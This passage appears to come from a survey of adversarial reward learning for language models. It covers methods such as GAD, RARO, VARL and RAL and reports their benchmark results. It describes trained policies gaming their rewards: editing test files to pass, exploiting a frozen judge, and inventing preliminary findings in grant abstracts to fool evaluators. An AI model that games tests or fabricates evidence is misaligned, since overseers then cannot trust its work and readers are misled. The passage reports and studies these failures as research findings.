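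### First uses on fine-tuning data

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether a reward model could get more out of ordinary fine-tuning data. Their explicit method, RFT, alternates between gradient updates to the reward model and training the policy. In the experiments, they ran only one round, training the reward model to contrast the whole dataset with the initial model's answers and then training the policy. The reward model had about a billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. Both models learned from 10,000 answers to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness.

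The resulting model scored higher than one trained by supervised fine-tuning. However, the model that graded the results had also selected the 10,000 training answers, so the test favoured the kind of answer that grader scores highly. A comparison using rejected answers is more informative. The dataset included a rejected answer for each prompt, and none of the methods trained on these. The model trained by supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected answers higher probability than the preferred ones, whereas the reward-based methods, which had used the model's own answers as a substitute for the rejected ones, favoured the preferred answers.

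Their implicit method, IRFT, needs no separate reward model. It inverts the softmax formula, so that the reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ plus a constant, and the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The formula's second term, which appears to push down the model's own answers, is zero. This is because a model's probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ under the model itself zero. The remaining term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. IRFT behaves differently in practice because it passes the difference between the two log-ratios through a logistic loss, which weights each pair, and because it reuses a batch of the model's answers for many steps.

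IRFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that Li and colleagues show to be a special case of IRFT, reached 61.02. The two methods differ in how often the model writes new answers for comparison. Over the equivalent of four passes through the data, writing new answers 2, 10 and 16 times gave average scores of 61.02, 61.03 and 60.25, so these runs offer no evidence that doing it more often helps.

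Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a base model on demonstrations and, instead of training a reward model, use the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the base model's as a fixed reward. If the fine-tuned model matched the expert, the gradient above would be zero at this reward, with the base model as $\pi_0$ and $\beta=1$. Training the base model on it would then only reproduce the fine-tuned model. They instead start from the fine-tuned model and train it further on this reward, moving it further from the base model in the same direction, using prompts that need no reference answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, this raised the average score over four benchmarks from 29.96 to 32.43.

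### Judges that train alongside the policy

More recent systems keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. They differ mainly in the supervision they need. Some use a *verifier*, a program that checks answers, for instance by running unit tests on code. The table summarises six systems. As before, $D$ is the probability that an answer came from the expert.

| System | Supervision | Reward for the policy |
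|---|---|---|
| GAD | A stronger model's answers | Raw score from a pairwise reward model |
| RARO | Reference answers | Verdict on a pair of answers, with partial credit for a tie |
| R-AIRL | Expert reasoning, plus corrupted copies of it | Scores for the reasoning |
| AIRL-S | Reasoning that led to correct answers, plus a correctness check | Scores for the reasoning, combined with pass or fail |
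| VARL | Demonstrations and a verifier | $D$ if the answer passes, otherwise zero |
| RAL | Reference answers | $D$ |

R-AIRL and AIRL-S are named after AIRL, which builds the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator. Both methods score the reasoning as well as the answer, so they need more than a collection of good answers. The descriptions in the table follow *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, by Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), who developed RAL.

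#### Copying a stronger model

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GAD to train small student models on the answers of GPT-5-Chat, whose token probabilities are not public. The reward model starts as a copy of the student and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss. Both models first warm up for one pass through the data. Without the reward model's warm-up, the student did barely better than one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

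GPT-4o graded answers to 500 held-out prompts. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, slightly above its teacher's 51.7. The GAD-trained student's answers were also a third longer than the teacher's, at 439 tokens compared with 329, so part of its score may reflect a grading bias towards detail. When human annotators compared answers, GAD's won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost every case.

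Ma and colleagues modified GAD by taking half of each reward-model batch from earlier students' answers. As with GAIL's replay buffers, the old samples change the reward. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time, and both otherwise give answer B. The reward for A then exceeds the reward for B by 2.77. If earlier students' answers were split evenly between A and B, mixing them in lowers the gap to 2.01. A still ranks above B, but the reward depends less on the latest student's answers.

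The proof that this reduces error assumes that the gain in stability outweighs the bias from old answers. In experiments, the modified method beat GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average, and the reward model's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once instead of six times.

#### A critic that can declare a tie

RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The critic receives a question with two answers, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains it to pick correctly. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gave a higher expected reward whenever its chance of choosing correctly was below 55%. The policy received 1 when the critic picked its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. After about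 150 steps, roughly 70% of the verdicts were ties.

A classifier that judged answers one at a time would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and its guesses would give the policy a noisy reward. RARO avoids this noise by letting its critic call a tie. On mathematics problems with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, RARO's accuracy was 41.3%. It fell to 38.6% without ties, 36.9% when the critic saw single answers and 35.9% when the critic didn't reason. It fell furthest, to 35.4%, without replay, when the critic saw only the current policy's answers. This was slightly below the 35.7% that supervised fine-tuning scored. Without replay, the policy cycled through a few tricks that the critic no longer recognised, until the critic called everything a tie.

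On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an expression equal to 24 from four given numbers, RARO solved 54.4% of the puzzles, compared with 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a verifier. On the mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO reached 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a verifier and 66.2% for training with one. For poems, which no program can verify, GPT-5 picked RARO's over the human originals 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for poems written after supervised fine-tuning.

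The critic was still useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 answers to each mathematics problem in a knockout tournament raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

#### Adding a verifier

*Right in the Right Way* uses demonstrations to teach the qualities a verifier misses. Its method, VARL, multiplies $D$ by the verifier's pass or fail, so an answer that fails gets zero reward, however human it looks. Using the logit instead of $D$ would punish some answers for being correct, because the logit can be negative, and would leave the reward with no upper limit.

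The test tasks included fixing bugs in short programs. A model trained on unit tests alone produced working code but rewrote the programs from scratch, although the prompt asked for minimal changes. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as a human programmer's. With the discriminator $D$ as the only reward, the edits were small but accuracy did not improve. The discriminator could easily learn that human fixes are short, but not whether a fix works.

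VARL also made cheating less common. In Countdown-Code, the model submits an arithmetic solution and a test file, and it can pass by editing the test. Policies trained on that flawed test cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model, compared with 1% for VARL. Cheating under VARL rose briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to associate it with the policy.

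### Reinforced adversarial learning

*Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (RAL; Bou and colleagues, 2026) uses reference answers as its only supervision. It uses separate models for the policy and the judge, which RARO combines, so the judge can be larger than the policy. TextGAIL (2021) had a similar structure, but it also trained the policy directly on expert text. Doing this for a reasoning model would require expert reasoning.

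Each training step works as follows.

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, with reasoning before each answer. An answer in the wrong format gets zero reward, and the judge never sees it.
2. The judge trains to classify single answers as reference or generated. It receives the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning, and replies with one token. $D$ is the probability of the token for "reference".
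3. The policy takes a GRPO step with $D$ as the reward and a penalty for leaving its starting model.

An *update gate* keeps the judge from becoming too accurate. The judge skips its update when a running average of its accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is 90% for multiplication and 75% elsewhere. In some experiments, the judge must update after 20 or 50 skips.

Bou and colleagues chose $D$ as the reward because it kept training stable. They also cite *Right in the Right Way*, which links this choice to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. That link assumes a new best judge for every candidate policy, but the judge stays fixed during a policy step. By the rule from the previous section, $D$ then corresponds instead to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference answers to an equal mixture of reference and policy answers. This divergence is also zero only when the policy's answers have the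 same distribution as the reference answers.

#### Tasks with checkable answers

Three tasks have either a single correct answer or an exact test of correctness, which RAL used only for evaluation. The tasks are multiplying two four-digit numbers, a version of Countdown-Code, and working out a molecule's formula from its SMILES string. SMILES is a text notation in which ethanol, whose formula is C2H6O, is written as CCO. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the sizes below are in billions of parameters.

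| Training | Multiplication, accuracy | Countdown-Code, average reward | SMILES, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier times judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, smallest judge | 0.861 (0.6) | 0.718 (1.7) | 0.773 (8) |
| RAL, largest judge in the comparison | 0.949 (4) | 0.878 (32) | 0.816 (32) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL's lead over the verifier lies within the 95% confidence intervals, so the two appear to have done about equally well. RAL also trained for longer. On Countdown-Code, a readable solution that fails still scores 0.2, so if every submission was readable, scores of 0.878 and 0.858 correspond to solving about 85% and 82% of the puzzles.

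RAL's lead on SMILES is too large to be sampling error. Bou and colleagues suggest that the verifier gave too little information early in training. If a policy is right one time in ten, all eight answers in a group are wrong 43% of the time. Every answer then gets the same reward, and the group gives GRPO no learning signal. The judge can still score a nearly correct answer above one that is far off, and its scores fell as the answers got further from the correct one. But supervised fine-tuning beat every other method on this task, so there was little need for a learned reward.

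Fine-tuning did so badly on multiplication because the model had to give the product without any working, whereas RAL let it reason first. It is still surprising that a judge could teach exact multiplication with a one-token verdict. This may be partly because a judge can reject many wrong products with little computation, by checking the last digit or the rough size.

#### The size of the judge

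Larger judges gave better rewards on all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse, while the policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the one trained with the verifier after 4,000 steps. Judge size may also explain why RAL succeeded where *Right in the Right Way* reported no gain in accuracy from its discriminator alone. That discriminator was the same size as the policy and had to assess whole programs, whereas RAL's Countdown-Code judge received only the arithmetic expression and a note on whether the test file had changed.

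Chi and colleagues found the opposite in GAD. Making the reward model at least twice as large did not help, and for the smallest student it lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. They conclude that the reward model and the student should be evenly matched. GAD has no update gate, so a stronger reward model may have gotten too far ahead of the student. GAD's chat answers also contain many stylistic differences that the reward model can exploit, while a number or a formula has almost none. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

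### What happens when the judge stays frozen

Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write abstracts of research papers. They used 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references but prompted the policy only for a plausible abstract, without mentioning the field. When they kept training the judge, nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical. The abstracts' diversity dipped and then returned to roughly its starting level.

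In a comparison run, the judge was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5. It compared each generated abstract with a real one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, an ecology topic that the evaluation did not count as biomedical.

The policy's half of the reward gradient is meant to prevent this. Suppose one reference in a thousand were about oysters and microplastics, and the policy wrote about them 98% of the time. The best judge would give such an abstract a $D$ of about 0.001, and the policy would have to change topic. The frozen judge evaluated abstracts one pair at a time, so it did not detect the policy's repetition.

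This run doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen judge was also a different model, compared pairs and gave rewards of only 0 or 1. Chi and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They trained a reward model against a fixed student for two passes through the data, then froze the reward model and trained the student on it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than its teacher's. The fixed student had presumably written few answers that long, so the reward model had little training in scoring them low. When the reward model kept training, the student remained stable for thousands of steps.

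### Grant abstracts, and the limits of resemblance

In RAL's hardest test, the policy had to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. To stabilise training, Bou and colleagues drew a third of each judge batch from a replay of the policy's answers over the previous 500 steps, each paired with its reference. They also computed the rewards with a slowly updated average of the judge's weights instead of the latest weights.

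Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they mistakenly picked the real one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Writer | Five language models | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The scientists, who all held or were studying for a biomedical doctorate, could not reliably tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. The policy had fooled them 44% of the time before RAL training, so the training made it only modestly better at fooling people. The language models detected differences that the scientists missed, and identified RAL's abstracts about two times in three.

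During training, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. Each dip probably occurred because the policy had found a new way to fool the judge, which worked until the judge learned to detect it. The abstracts also became more coherent, and later ones included a hypothesis derived from preliminary findings and experiments planned to rule out other explanations.

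The policy invented those preliminary findings. One abstract, on acute kidney injury, reports that a new nanomedicine outperformed the leading drug candidate in mice, although the policy had only the title to work from. The abstract fooled all five language models and most of the scientists who judged it. Real proposals describe preliminary results, so an abstract without any would be easier to detect. The judge also could not check whether an experiment had taken place, so the training rewarded convincing fabrication. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge, so that the judge could check an abstract against them.

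In multiplication, resembling the references is the same as being right, because the only reference answer to each question is the correct product. The two differ when the references contain something the judge can't check or are flawed. In the Countdown-Code data that *Right in the Right Way* used, a tenth of the demonstrations cheated by editing the test, so a policy that matched them perfectly would cheat one time in ten.
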